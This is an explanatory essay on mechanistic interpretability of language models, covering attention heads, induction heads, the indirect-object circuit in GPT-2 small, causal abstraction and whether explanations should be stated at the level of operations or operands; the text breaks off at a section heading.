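# Operations and operands in language models: at which level should a computation be explained?

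## How a transformer computes, and what operation and operand mean

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until these predictions are good, so no programmer writes the procedure the model follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what that procedure is. They can often state the same finding at more than one level of generality, and it isn't always clear which level is right.

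*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". One description is that the model attended to "Sally" and copied it. Another is that the model copied what followed the previous occurrence of the current word. Both fit this run, so the question is which one explains the computation. Only the second would also cover a text about Uncle Bob, but it is a riskier claim because it concerns many runs that nobody has inspected. Kamath and colleagues reject the first because it leaves out why the model attended to "Sally" rather than to some other word.

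The *operand*, or token-level content, is the particular word or meaning that a computation works on in a given run, such as "Sally". The *operation* is what the computation does to the operand, described in a way that holds for many different operands, such as "copy what came next last time". In March 2025, Anthropic reported that when Claude has to give the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same internal representations of smallness and oppositeness become active. Smallness is the operand, and taking the opposite is the operation. However, finding an active representation of oppositeness doesn't yet establish that the model applies the same procedure to "small" and to "hot".

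### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) mentions a tokenizer that splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability". Copying a token and copying a word are therefore different tasks, and *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports separate components for each.

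The transformer is the standard architecture for language models. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result back to it. The running total at each position is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into one number, called a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

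*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and the layers communicate only through it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works in only 64 or 128. One position's vector can therefore hold several facts in different directions, for instance that this token is "Sally" and that the previous token was "Aunt". A later component can read one of those facts and ignore the other. If components couldn't read selectively, it would make little sense to look for operations that stay fixed while the content varies.

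The layers alternate between two kinds. An *MLP layer* transforms the vector at each position without using information from any other position. It expands the vector, passes it through a non-linear function that suppresses weak values, and shrinks it again. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe these layers as the main place where a model combines properties and recalls facts, such as the city where the Golden Gate Bridge stands. An *attention layer* consists of several *attention heads* working in parallel, and only these heads move information between positions.

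### Inside an attention head

Write $x_q$ for the vector at the position that the head is updating (the query position) and $x_k$ for the vector at a position it may look at (a key position, either an earlier one or the query position itself). The head first computes a score for each pair:

$$s_{qk} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$$

It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, using a function called softmax:

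$$a_{qk} = \frac{e^{s_{qk}}}{\sum_{j \le q} e^{s_{qj}}}$$

Then it transforms the vector at each key position, takes the weighted sum, and adds that to the residual stream at $q$:

$$\text{output}_q = \sum_{k \le q} a_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, x_k$$

Saying that a head "attends" to a position means only that its attention weight there is large. The matrix $W_{QK}$ belongs to the *QK circuit*, the part of the head that determines where it attends. $W_{OV}$ belongs to the *OV circuit*, which determines what the head moves from those positions and in what form.

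A small example has three key positions: a name, a filler word and the current "Aunt". Each vector has four entries, which record whether the token is "Aunt", whether the previous token was "Aunt", whether the token is "Sally" and whether it is "Martha". $W_{QK}$ has a single non-zero entry, a 2, which pairs "this token is Aunt" at the query with "the previous token was Aunt" at the key. $W_{OV}$ passes on the two name entries and drops the rest. When the name follows an "Aunt", the scores are 2, 0 and 0. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^0$ is 1, the name's weight is 7.39 / 9.39, or about 0.79, and the other two weights are about 0.11 each.

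| First position holds | Scores | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sally", after "Aunt" | 2, 0, 0 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.79 of "Sally" |
| "Martha", after "Aunt" | 2, 0, 0 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.79 of "Martha" |
| "Sally", after some other word | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 of "Sally" |

Changing the name changes the head's output but not its attention weights, because the attention score doesn't depend on the name. If the word before the name is changed instead, the same name is still there to copy, but the head no longer attends to it.

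Elhage and colleagues pointed out that, in general, where a head attends is separable from what it moves. They suggested a thought experiment in which one runs a model, saves the attention weights, and runs it again with those weights frozen. In a model with only attention layers and no normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. In practice the separation is limited, because both matrices act on the same vector $x_k$, so swapping a word will often change the score as well. Softmax also makes each weight depend on the scores at all the other positions. Many current models also rotate queries and keys according to position. Kamath and colleagues note that this adds positional information that the residual stream doesn't contain.

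The toy head works with any name, but only with the word "Aunt". A more general head would have an entry like that 2 for every word in the vocabulary, pairing "this token is X" with "the previous token was X". The two heads would behave identically on the Aunt Sally sentence, so one has to try other words or read the weights to know which one a model contains.

### The induction head

The general version exists, and was one of the first mechanisms anyone worked out in a transformer. Elhage and colleagues found it in 2021 in models with two attention layers and no MLP layers, and called it an *induction head*. It depends on a head in an earlier layer. On the Aunt Sally text, the minimal mechanism would work as follows.

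1. At the first "Sally", a head in an earlier layer attends one position back. It writes into the residual stream at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head, in a later layer, forms its query from the current token. Its QK circuit gives a high score wherever the stored previous token matches.
3. The match is at the first "Sally", so most of the weight goes there.
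4. The OV circuit copies the identity of the token at that position and writes it in the direction that raises the logit for "Sally".

The induction head searches for "Aunt" but attends to the token after it, because the earlier head has written the label "Aunt" one position forward. A one-layer model can't do this because it has no earlier head to write the label. If the current token hasn't occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and contributes almost nothing.

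Elhage and colleagues checked this account of induction heads in two ways. First, they fed a model a repeated sequence of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. Second, they examined the weights. If $W_{OV}$, combined with the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to logits, has mostly positive eigenvalues, then tokens on average raise their own logits, which amounts to copying. A similar test on the QK side detects matching. The induction heads scored near the maximum on both tests. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that the test measures an average, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

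The name "induction head" has since come to refer to both the mechanism and a behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) identified induction heads in larger models by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, where they attend to the token that followed the current one earlier and make it more likely to be predicted next. A head can pass that test without using the two-head mechanism above, and it may do something else on ordinary text, where repetition is not the only clue to the next token. Even in the Aunt Sally case, Claude 3.5 Haiku matches on more than the word "Aunt".

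### Features, circuits, patching and ablation

A *feature* is a direction in a model's activations that represents a recognisable property, such as "first name". The activations are the numbers the model computes in a particular run, as opposed to its fixed weights. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a Golden Gate Bridge feature in an earlier Claude model, which became active for descriptions of the bridge in many languages and for pictures of it. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The second finding matters more, because a direction can correlate with a property without the model using it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes components, such as attention heads, which are places where computation happens and exist by design, from features, such as "first name", which are hypotheses about the variables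 a model uses and have to be argued for.

A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that together carry out a behaviour. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines it as the part of a model that computes later features from earlier ones, while in many experiments it is simply a list of heads and the links between them. A behaviour may have more than one circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a plain copying task from five models, varying how common the copied tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. A difference between two circuits is therefore weak evidence that they perform different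 computations.

*Activation patching* is the main way to test what an internal value causes. The experimenter runs the model on a clean text and on a corrupted text that lacks the relevant information, saves the activations, and then repeats one run with a single value replaced by the corresponding value from the other. If restoring one head's clean output in the corrupted run brings back the right answer, that output was sufficient to restore it; if inserting the corrupted value into the clean run destroys the answer, the clean value was necessary. The choice of corrupted text determines what the experiment tests. Swapping "Sally" for "Martha" tracks where the model carries the name but reveals much less about the rule that selects it.

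*Ablation* removes a component's contribution. The crudest way is to set its output to zero. Another way, mean ablation, is to replace the output with its average over many texts, which keeps only what the outputs have in common. If a head always outputs some name, averaging removes the information about which name it was but preserves the information that it was a name, so mean ablation can affect operand and operation differently.

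### The indirect object task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) combined these tools to study how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes a text like "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI), and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, still describes it as canonical. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the other one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. The task can be solved by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one left over. Wang and colleagues traced a circuit of 26 heads, in three main groups, that implements this procedure.

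- **Duplicate-token heads** act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name is a repeat, including where the first one stood. Some induction heads contribute the same information by another route.
- **S-inhibition heads** (S for subject) act at the end of the sentence. They attend to the second "John", pick up that signal, and pass it into the queries of the name mover heads, which then give less weight to "John".
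- **Name mover heads** also act at the end. They attend to the names in the sentence, by now mostly to "Mary", and copy what they attend to into the output.

Wang and colleagues found evidence in the weights that name movers copy names in general, not just "Mary". They took the vectors for names from the early part of the model, applied a name mover's OV matrix, and checked whether the same name was among the top five output tokens. It was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They tested 100 English first names, each one token long, so the result covers only names of that kind.

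When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, performance on the task fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They called these heads *backup name movers* but couldn't explain them. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the strength of an upstream signal gradually instead of deleting it, and measured how much certain later components helped or hurt the answer. Within the normal range, this effect $E$ was close to a straight line, $E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal and $\gamma$ a fixed coefficient. When $\gamma$ is negative, the component counteracts the signal all the time, and deleting the signal only removes this opposition. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed this law, all with a negative coefficient. A head that starts to matter after an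 ablation may therefore have been doing the same thing before it.

The part of the IOI work that bears most directly on operations and operands concerns what the S-inhibition heads write. There are two signals. A token signal carries the repeated name itself ("avoid John"), and a position signal carries its location ("avoid the name that stood there"), whichever name that was. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in S-inhibition outputs from altered sentences and measured the gap between the logits for the right and the wrong name, normally 3.55. With outputs from a sentence that had other names in the same places, the gap shrank to 2.45, and the model still favoured "Mary". With outputs from a sentence in which the first two names had changed places, it fell to −0.99, and the model favoured "John". Across all the combinations they tried, the gap was roughly

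$$2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each $S$ is 1 for an intact signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. Most of the effect, then, came from a pointer that would work for any name, and a smaller part from the name itself.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) re-examined the circuit feature by feature and reported that the earlier understanding was incomplete. The pointer is less abstract than it looked, because it encodes whether a name comes before or after the word "and". In all fifteen of the original sentence templates, the two names stand on either side of an "and", so swapping them changed both their position and their side of the "and", and the 2022 experiments could not separate the two.

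## What a level of explanation is, and when two computations count as the same

"Copy what came next last time" sounds like a higher-level description than "copy 'Sally'". Whether it is one depends on what "level" means. In *Levels*, Craver (2015) lists uses of the word for sizes, organisation, processing, implementation and explanation, among others. The two accounts that matter most for language models are David Marr's levels of analysis and the levels of mechanism that Carl Craver and other philosophers of science describe.

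### Marr's levels and nested mechanisms

Marr, who worked on vision, held that a machine that processes information needs to be described at three levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, restate these levels for neural networks. The *computational* level covers what the machine computes and why. The *algorithmic* level covers how it represents its input and output, and what procedure leads from one to the other. The *implementational* level covers how this is physically realised. Marr's own example was a cash register. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of teaching notes, summarises its three levels as the theory of addition, the procedure of adding the least significant digits first and carrying, and the wires and transistors.

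The number of levels has varied. Marr's *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* named four. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) also uses four, including an extra one for *primitives*, the basic operations and representations that an algorithm combines.

If the operation were a higher level than the operand in Marr's sense, "Sally" should drop out as one moves up. It doesn't:

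| Marr's level | Operand | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | the word that followed "Aunt" before | predict that what followed a word once will follow it again |
| Algorithmic | a label that stands for "Sally" | find the position labelled "previous token was Aunt", then copy the token there |
| Implementational | a vector in the residual stream | multiplication by $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$, and softmax |

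Every row includes both an operand and an operation. Marr's algorithmic level explicitly includes a representation and a procedure, and Vilas and colleagues list primitive operations and primitive representations together.

With levels of mechanism, however, a working part is at a lower level than the whole it belongs to. The IOI circuit contains name mover heads, and each name mover contains a QK circuit and an OV circuit. That makes three levels, and one could continue down to single weights. *Philosophy of Neuroscience* contrasts this with Marr's scheme, whose levels are different perspectives on one system. *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels* objects to Marr on this point, because brains and computers have many layers of parts within parts, and a scheme with two or three levels hides most of them.

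Operand and operation don't fit this account either, because "Sally" isn't a part of copying in the way that a head is a part of a circuit. Philosophers usually define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. The vector for "Sally" is something like an entity and copying is an activity, and both belong to the same level of the same mechanism.

### Argument and function, instance and generalisation

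A simpler idea is that the operation is a function and the operand is its argument. In $3^2$, squaring is the function and 3 is the argument, and we wouldn't call squaring a higher level than 3. On this reading, copying is a function that the model applies to "Sally" in a given run.

In the Aunt Sally run, however, "the model copied 'Sally'" is an instance of "the model copied what followed the current word last time". The first description already includes an operation, copying, as well as an operand, "Sally". When people call the second, the operation description, higher-level, they usually mean that it is more general.

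The two relations need different evidence. Showing that a model treats argument and function separately requires changing one and checking that the other stays the same, while showing that a generalisation holds requires trying many inputs. The toy head with the single entry for "Aunt" passes the first test, because changing the name does not change the attention weights, but it fails the second, because it does not work after "Uncle". Generality also comes in degrees. A rule could cover any name after "Aunt", any name after a family title, or any token after any repeated token.

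Whether something counts as an argument or a function can also depend on which component we consider. Vilas and colleagues define factual recall as completing a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as France, capital and Paris. If "France" is the input, fetching the capital is the operation. But for a component that looks up subject and relation together, "capital" is another input. Similarly, the oppositeness feature that Anthropic found in Claude represents an operation, but later components can read it as content.

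### Why attention is not the operation and the MLP layer is not the content

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes features, which describe what a model represents, from the computations that transform and route that content. It doesn't assign the two to different kinds of layer, with attention heads performing operations and MLP layers storing content, and there are good reasons not to.

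Attention heads work on content throughout: the toy head searches for one word, "Aunt", and moves another, "Sally".

MLP layers transform what they receive. A common account treats an MLP layer as a set of key-value pairs, in which the key detects a pattern such as "France" with "capital" and the value adds associated information such as "Paris". On this account, the layer can be seen as storing content, and also as performing an operation, since it detects a pattern and adds something in response. Vilas and colleagues note that attention layers can do this too. They also cite a finding by Hase and colleagues that locating a fact in the middle MLP layers doesn't mean that changing those layers will edit the fact well. They suggest that researchers may have misjudged what the layers do because they stopped investigating once they had located the information.

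Arithmetic gives a sharper counterexample. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trained small networks to add numbers as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. In some of their transformers, attention gave every position the same weight whatever the numbers were, so it could only mix the two inputs, and the MLP layer had to work out the sum. The architecture does guarantee that information moves between positions only through attention, but that guarantee covers just where information can go.

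### Causal abstraction

If the architecture doesn't settle which operation a network performs, one needs a test that compares a proposed description with the network. The usual one is *causal abstraction*. A high-level model, such as a short algorithm, is faithful to a network if intervening on the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding intervention on the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

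$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The map $\omega$ gives the matching intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. Many of the interventions are activation patches.

Their main example comes from psychology. A subject sees two pairs of shapes and has to say whether the pairs show the same relation, so that "both pairs match" and "neither pair matches" both call for a yes. The proposed algorithm has three steps: check whether the first pair matches ($B_1$), check whether the second pair matches ($B_2$), and answer yes if $B_1 = B_2$. In a slightly simplified version of their network, the shapes are numbers $x_1$ to $x_4$, each 0 or 1, and the network computes

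$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$$

and the same for the second pair, giving $h_3$ and $h_4$. Its output is $y = |(h_1 + h_2) - (h_3 + h_4)|$, where 0 means yes. The translation is that the first pair matches when $h_1 = h_2$, and the second when $h_3 = h_4$.

On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pair differs and the second matches, so the answer should be no, and the network outputs $y = 1$, which means no. If we set $B_1$ to "matches" in the algorithm, its answer changes to yes. To make the corresponding change in the network, we replace $h_1$ and $h_2$ with their values from a run in which the first pair did match. Both become 0, so $y$ becomes 0, which means yes. Every such swap on these inputs gives the same answer in the algorithm and the network.

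The test can rule out an algorithm that gives the right answer on all sixteen inputs. Suppose an algorithm counts the ones and says yes if the total is even, and that it first stores the count for the first pair, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The network has $h_1 = h_2 = 0$ both when the first pair is 0, 0 and when it is 1, 1. Nothing after the input distinguishes a count of 0 from a count of 2, so the network has no stored count to intervene on.

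A description of a network can be faithful for some inputs and wrong for others. If a third shape, coded as 2, is added, the pairs (0, 1) and (0, 2) each contain different shapes, so the answer should be yes. But $h_1 + h_2 = 1$ and $h_3 + h_4 = 2$, so this simplified network outputs no. The "same or different" algorithm was a faithful abstraction for two shapes only. Geiger and colleagues similarly argue that a child who succeeds with faces and shapes but fails with arrows would represent sameness at best within a limited domain.

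Trained networks are rarely this tidy. In earlier work, Geiger and others studied a network that had learned the task from examples. They found no group of neurons that corresponded to $B_1$, but the algorithm fitted once they rotated the axes of a hidden layer. The amount of translation allowed matters, because without restrictions almost any algorithm can be made to fit almost any network.

### Four senses of "the same operation"

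Causal abstraction compares one algorithm with one network. Whether two runs, or two networks, perform the same operation is a further question, and computer scientists have asked a version of it about algorithms in general. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise relation captures the ordinary idea of "the same algorithm". Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers has one version that subtracts repeatedly and another that divides. The division version needs fewer steps, and a child who can subtract but not divide can run only the subtraction version, yet mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm. They also use that name when the method is applied to polynomials. Blass and colleagues ask whether quicksort is one algorithm or a different one for each kind of thing it sorts, which is very nearly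 the question about operation and operand.

They answer that it depends on the purpose. Someone running a program cares about its speed, while someone using it in a proof cares about the idea behind it. Even for a fixed purpose, a series of changes that each seem trivial can produce a clearly different algorithm. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), a later paper with the same title, therefore proposes measuring a distance between programs. It argues that requiring only identical input and output is too loose, because a fast method and a brute-force search can give the same answers, and that requiring identical code is too strict.

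For language models, "these two runs share an operation" can mean at least four things.

1. **Same component.** Both runs depend on the same head or layer. The general induction head is a hard case. If it has a separate matching entry for every word, then the Aunt Sally text uses one entry and a text about Uncle Bob uses another. The head is the same, but it could contain one rule or a long list of exceptions. A real head has too few dimensions to keep all the entries independent, but it may still treat some groups of words differently.

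2. **Same attention role.** In both runs, a head attends to a position that stands in the same relation to the rest of the text, such as the token after the current word's earlier occurrence. Suppose a head finds "Sally" and "Martha" equally well, but its OV circuit raises the logit of "Sally" and lowers that of "Martha". The eigenvalue test for copying, being an average, could miss this. The head's search is the same in both runs and its effect is opposite.

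3. **Same signal.** A *signal* is the low-dimensional part of a position's vector that causes a given head to attend where it does. In the IOI task, name movers respond both to a pointer and to the repeated name itself. If the pointer did most of the work in one sentence and the name in another, the heads would still end up attending to "Mary" in both, so the runs would share an attention role without sharing a signal. A signal is also easy to mislabel, as the history of that pointer shows.

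4. **Same abstract algorithm in different parts.** One high-level model is a faithful abstraction of both computations, even if no component or signal matches. Clock arithmetic is the best-studied hard case.

Networks trained on clock arithmetic usually place each number on a circle, as on a clock face. In some networks, called *clocks*, the vector after the attention layer points to the sum of the two numbers' angles. In others, called *pizzas*, that vector is the average of the two numbers' positions. On a clock with twelve hours, 1 + 5 and 3 + 3 both give 6. A clock network represents both sums by the same vector, at the 6, while a pizza network represents them by vectors that point the same way but differ in length. The vector for 3 + 3 has length 1, and the one for 1 + 5 has length 0.5 because 1 and 5 lie apart on the circle and partly cancel. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) therefore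 treated clocks and pizzas as qualitatively different algorithms.

McCracken and colleagues disagree. They compare both clocks and pizzas to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. They found that in both clocks and pizzas, neurons become active only for a group of numbers that are close together in a certain sense, and the correct answer is where the groups for several different spacings overlap. The exact theorem requires spacings that divide the size of the clock, so they call the shared algorithm an approximate version.

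The two kinds of network differ in the vector that leaves the attention layer but agree in how the later neurons narrow down the answer, so there is no contradiction. Whether they share an operation depends on which variables the high-level model includes, and one has to choose those variables before comparing the networks.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, at a level of abstraction fixed beforehand. To test two models without first interpreting either, they make variants of each by altering components that don't matter for the task, so the variants should share the original's algorithm. Then they check whether a model's internal representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. A score of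 1 means that the two models can't be told apart by their representations.

On the IOI task, models from the same family, GPT-2 or Pythia, scored high when compared with each other, averaging 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other. Comparisons between the two families averaged only 0.13. "Output the name that occurs only once" describes the task for both families, so at that level of description their computations would count as the same. Scores can also fall in between. Among small hand-built networks that checked whether a list was a permutation, four that sorted the list in different ways averaged 0.43 with one another, but 0.01 with two that counted duplicates.

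### Content first, operation first, or both

Some researchers give the content-level description priority, though nobody seems to have defended that as a general position in print. It is implicit in studies that label the features active on one text and present the resulting path as the explanation. The argument would be roughly that an explanation of a run should cite what made a difference in that run, namely particular activations with particular contents, such as "Sally". A general rule adds claims about runs that nobody has examined, so on this view the content is the explanation and the rule is at most a conjecture about other cases.

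The problem with this argument is its second premise. "Sally" affected what the model wrote but perhaps not where it attended, as with the toy head. Kamath and colleagues pointed to this difference when they rejected "it copied 'Sally'" as an explanation. A defender can fairly reply that "the previous token was Aunt" is also content, and that a complete account would list it. But the defender then concedes a good deal, because the account now explains the choice of position by something that would hold for any name, and so is already partly general.

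On the opposite view, the operation is the explanation and the operand only fills in a blank. Researchers assume this when they name attention heads after what they do, such as "induction head" or "name mover". The argument for it has two premises. Ayonrinde and Jaburi supply the main one, that what we want to explain about a neural network is how it generalises. The other is that only what stays the same when the content changes can explain success on new content. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't draw the conclusion themselves, since they define the ideal explanation as computations *over* representations. There is some evidence for the premises. Geiger and colleagues report work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located inside a model helped to predict its behaviour on changed versions of a task. One example is judging whether a price lies between two numbers, where the currency might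 be Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

I think the operation deserves priority only where someone has shown that it generalises. The network may instead have memorised its answers or use a loose collection of rules of thumb, in which case a neat general description explains nothing. We can check by stating the range of the operation and testing it at the edges. A narrow operation, such as "copies English first names that are one token long", still counts. But as exceptions accumulate, the range shrinks towards a list of cases, which is the content-first explanation.

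A third view is that neither description has priority in general. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue for it most fully in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, where they argue against what they call the "One True Decomposition" of a network.

1. Mechanistic interpretability looks for mechanisms, as biology and neuroscience do.
2. Mechanisms contain further mechanisms. Whatever a part does, one can ask how it does it, and the answer is often a mechanism one level down.
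3. No level is more real or more mechanistic than the others.
4. Which level matters most depends on the aim, such as controlling outputs, understanding generalisation or detecting deception.

They conclude that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. One of their examples is *feature splitting*, in which a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks activations down into features) yields more or fewer features depending on the experimenter's settings. This looks like a failure only if there is one correct set to find. Craver (2015), in *Mechanisms and Emergence*, likewise denies that a mechanism has a uniquely correct number of levels. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers already work this way without arguing for it. For instance, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*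 (2026) presents accounts in terms of neurons, features, circuits and populations of neurons as compatible.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold the opposing view, that each network has a unique "ur-explanation" which researchers try to recover. Adapting an argument from the philosophy of science, they say it would be a miracle if a network predicted new cases so well without internal structure that corresponds to something in the world, so there is a real structure to find. This supports the claim that some descriptions are right and others wrong, but it gives much less support to uniqueness, because one structure can have several true descriptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on what its user wants to do and how much precision that takes, so in practice the two sides disagree less than their stated positions suggest.

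Pluralism also has a gap when applied to operations and operands, because the argument of Williams and colleagues is about parts within parts, and an operand isn't a part of an operation. A better premise for this case is that the two descriptions answer different questions about the same run. The operand description explains why the model wrote "Sally" and not "Martha", since "Sally" was the name in that position. The operation description explains why the model took the name from that position and not from another, since that was the position after "Aunt".

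Even if the right level of explanation depends on the question, a description can still be false. Whether a head works only after "Aunt" or after any word is a matter of fact, so the two descriptions can't both be true of the same model, whatever question we ask.

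## Small models: lookup tables, general rules and unseen symbols

Very small models are the easiest place to find out whether a head works only after "Aunt" or after any word, because we can read the answer directly from their weights. Elhage and colleagues began with models that have one attention layer and no MLP layer. Every head in these models reads the tokens themselves, since no earlier layer has added anything to them.

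### Two tables for each head

A model with no layers receives the current token as a vector $t$, which has a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The embedding matrix $W_E$ turns $t$ into the vector that enters the residual stream, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the residual stream into logits, so the logits are $W_U W_E\,t$. The product $W_U W_E$ is a table with a row and a column for every token. It can only record which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

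With one attention layer, the vectors that a head reads are $x_q = W_E t_q$ and $x_k = W_E t_k$. If we leave out positions and normalisation and put these into the formula for the attention score, we get

$$s_{qk} = t_q^{\top}\,(W_E^{\top} W_{QK} W_E)\,t_k$$

Multiplying the head's output by $W_U$ gives its contribution to the logits:

$$\sum_{k \le q} a_{qk}\,(W_U W_{OV} W_E)\,t_k$$

Each pair of brackets contains another table over pairs of tokens. The *QK table*, $W_E^{\top} W_{QK} W_E$, contains a score for each pairing of a current token with an earlier token it might attend to. The *OV table*, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, lists how much each attended token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. One entry from each table makes a *skip-trigram*: an earlier token, the current token and a next token. In "keep … in mind", the head attends from "in" to "keep", and "keep" raises the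 logit of "mind". Others are harder to recognise. Elhage and colleagues found one that links "Israel" and "K" to "nes", which makes sense only if one knows that Israel's parliament is the Knesset.

The tables describe the computation entirely at the level of content, since they list what every token does and contain no general rule. Elhage and colleagues compare this kind of understanding to having a large database. The algorithm is no longer a mystery, but nobody could hold all of it in their head. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has some 2.5 billion pairs, and each head has two tables of that size.

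A plain list of skip-trigrams also doesn't show that when a head attends more to one token, it attends less to the others. Suppose a head gives the programming keyword "def" a far higher score than "keep", and the entries for "def" in the OV table are all zero. Then the head would help to predict "keep … in mind" in ordinary prose, but not in text that contains "def". No single skip-trigram expresses this condition, but one can work it out by comparing scores in the QK table.

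### Why the tables can't be arbitrary

The model doesn't store these tables. Most of these models have a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 12 heads of 64 dimensions each. A head computes its scores with a query matrix and a key matrix of 64 × 768 weights each, or 98,304 weights in total. That is one weight for about every 25,000 entries in the QK table. The embedding matrix adds 38 million weights, but all the heads share it.

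Each token therefore gets 64 numbers as a query and 64 numbers as a key, and the score for a pair is

$$s = q_1k_1 + q_2k_2 + \dots + q_{64}k_{64}$$

The table has *rank* at most 64, which means that one can pick 64 of its rows and write every other row as a weighted sum of them. Even if training could set all of these numbers freely for every token, there would be about 6.4 million of them, 0.25% of the number of entries in the table.

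The effect is clearest at rank one, where each token has a single query number and a single key number. If the query number is 1 for "at" and 2 for "in", the row for "in" is twice the row for "at". The head then ranks all earlier tokens in the same order for both, so it can't score "keep" above "look" for "in" and "look" above "keep" for "at". With 64 dimensions the rows can vary much more, but 50,000 rows still can't all be unrelated. Tokens with similar query numbers will have similar rows.

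A low-rank table can approximate some general rules. An exact table for "attend to an earlier copy of the same token" would have 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so its rank would be 50,000, but a table of rank 64 can approximate it. If every token's 64 numbers are a unit vector in a random direction, and the head uses the same vector as query and key, each token scores 1 with itself and usually between −0.25 and 0.25 with any other token. So a general induction head doesn't need a separate matching entry for every token, although it will sometimes match two different tokens whose vectors happen to be close.

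However, shared structure needn't be a sensible rule. Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head which promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". If "in" and "at" both put an attention weight of 0.5 on "keep", and "keep" raises the logits of "mind" and "bay" by 4 each, then the head raises both logits by 0.5 × 4 = 2 after either preposition.

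| Current token | Attention to "keep" | Effect on "mind" | Effect on "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in" | 0.5 | +2 | +2 |
| "at" | 0.5 | +2 | +2 |

The head can't favour "bay" only after "at", because what it promotes depends on "keep" alone. Another head, or the direct table $W_U W_E$, would have to lower "bay" after "in". The error would occur even if both tables had full rank, because it comes from splitting a fact about three tokens into two facts about pairs. A lookup table of three-token phrases wouldn't make this mistake, but it would need 125 trillion entries. Elhage and colleagues saw such errors frequently in their one-layer models, though they didn't measure how much the errors hurt performance. The errors are good evidence that these heads don't store phrases one at a time, but a general rule about English wouldn't include "in bay" either.

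### Copying as a general rule

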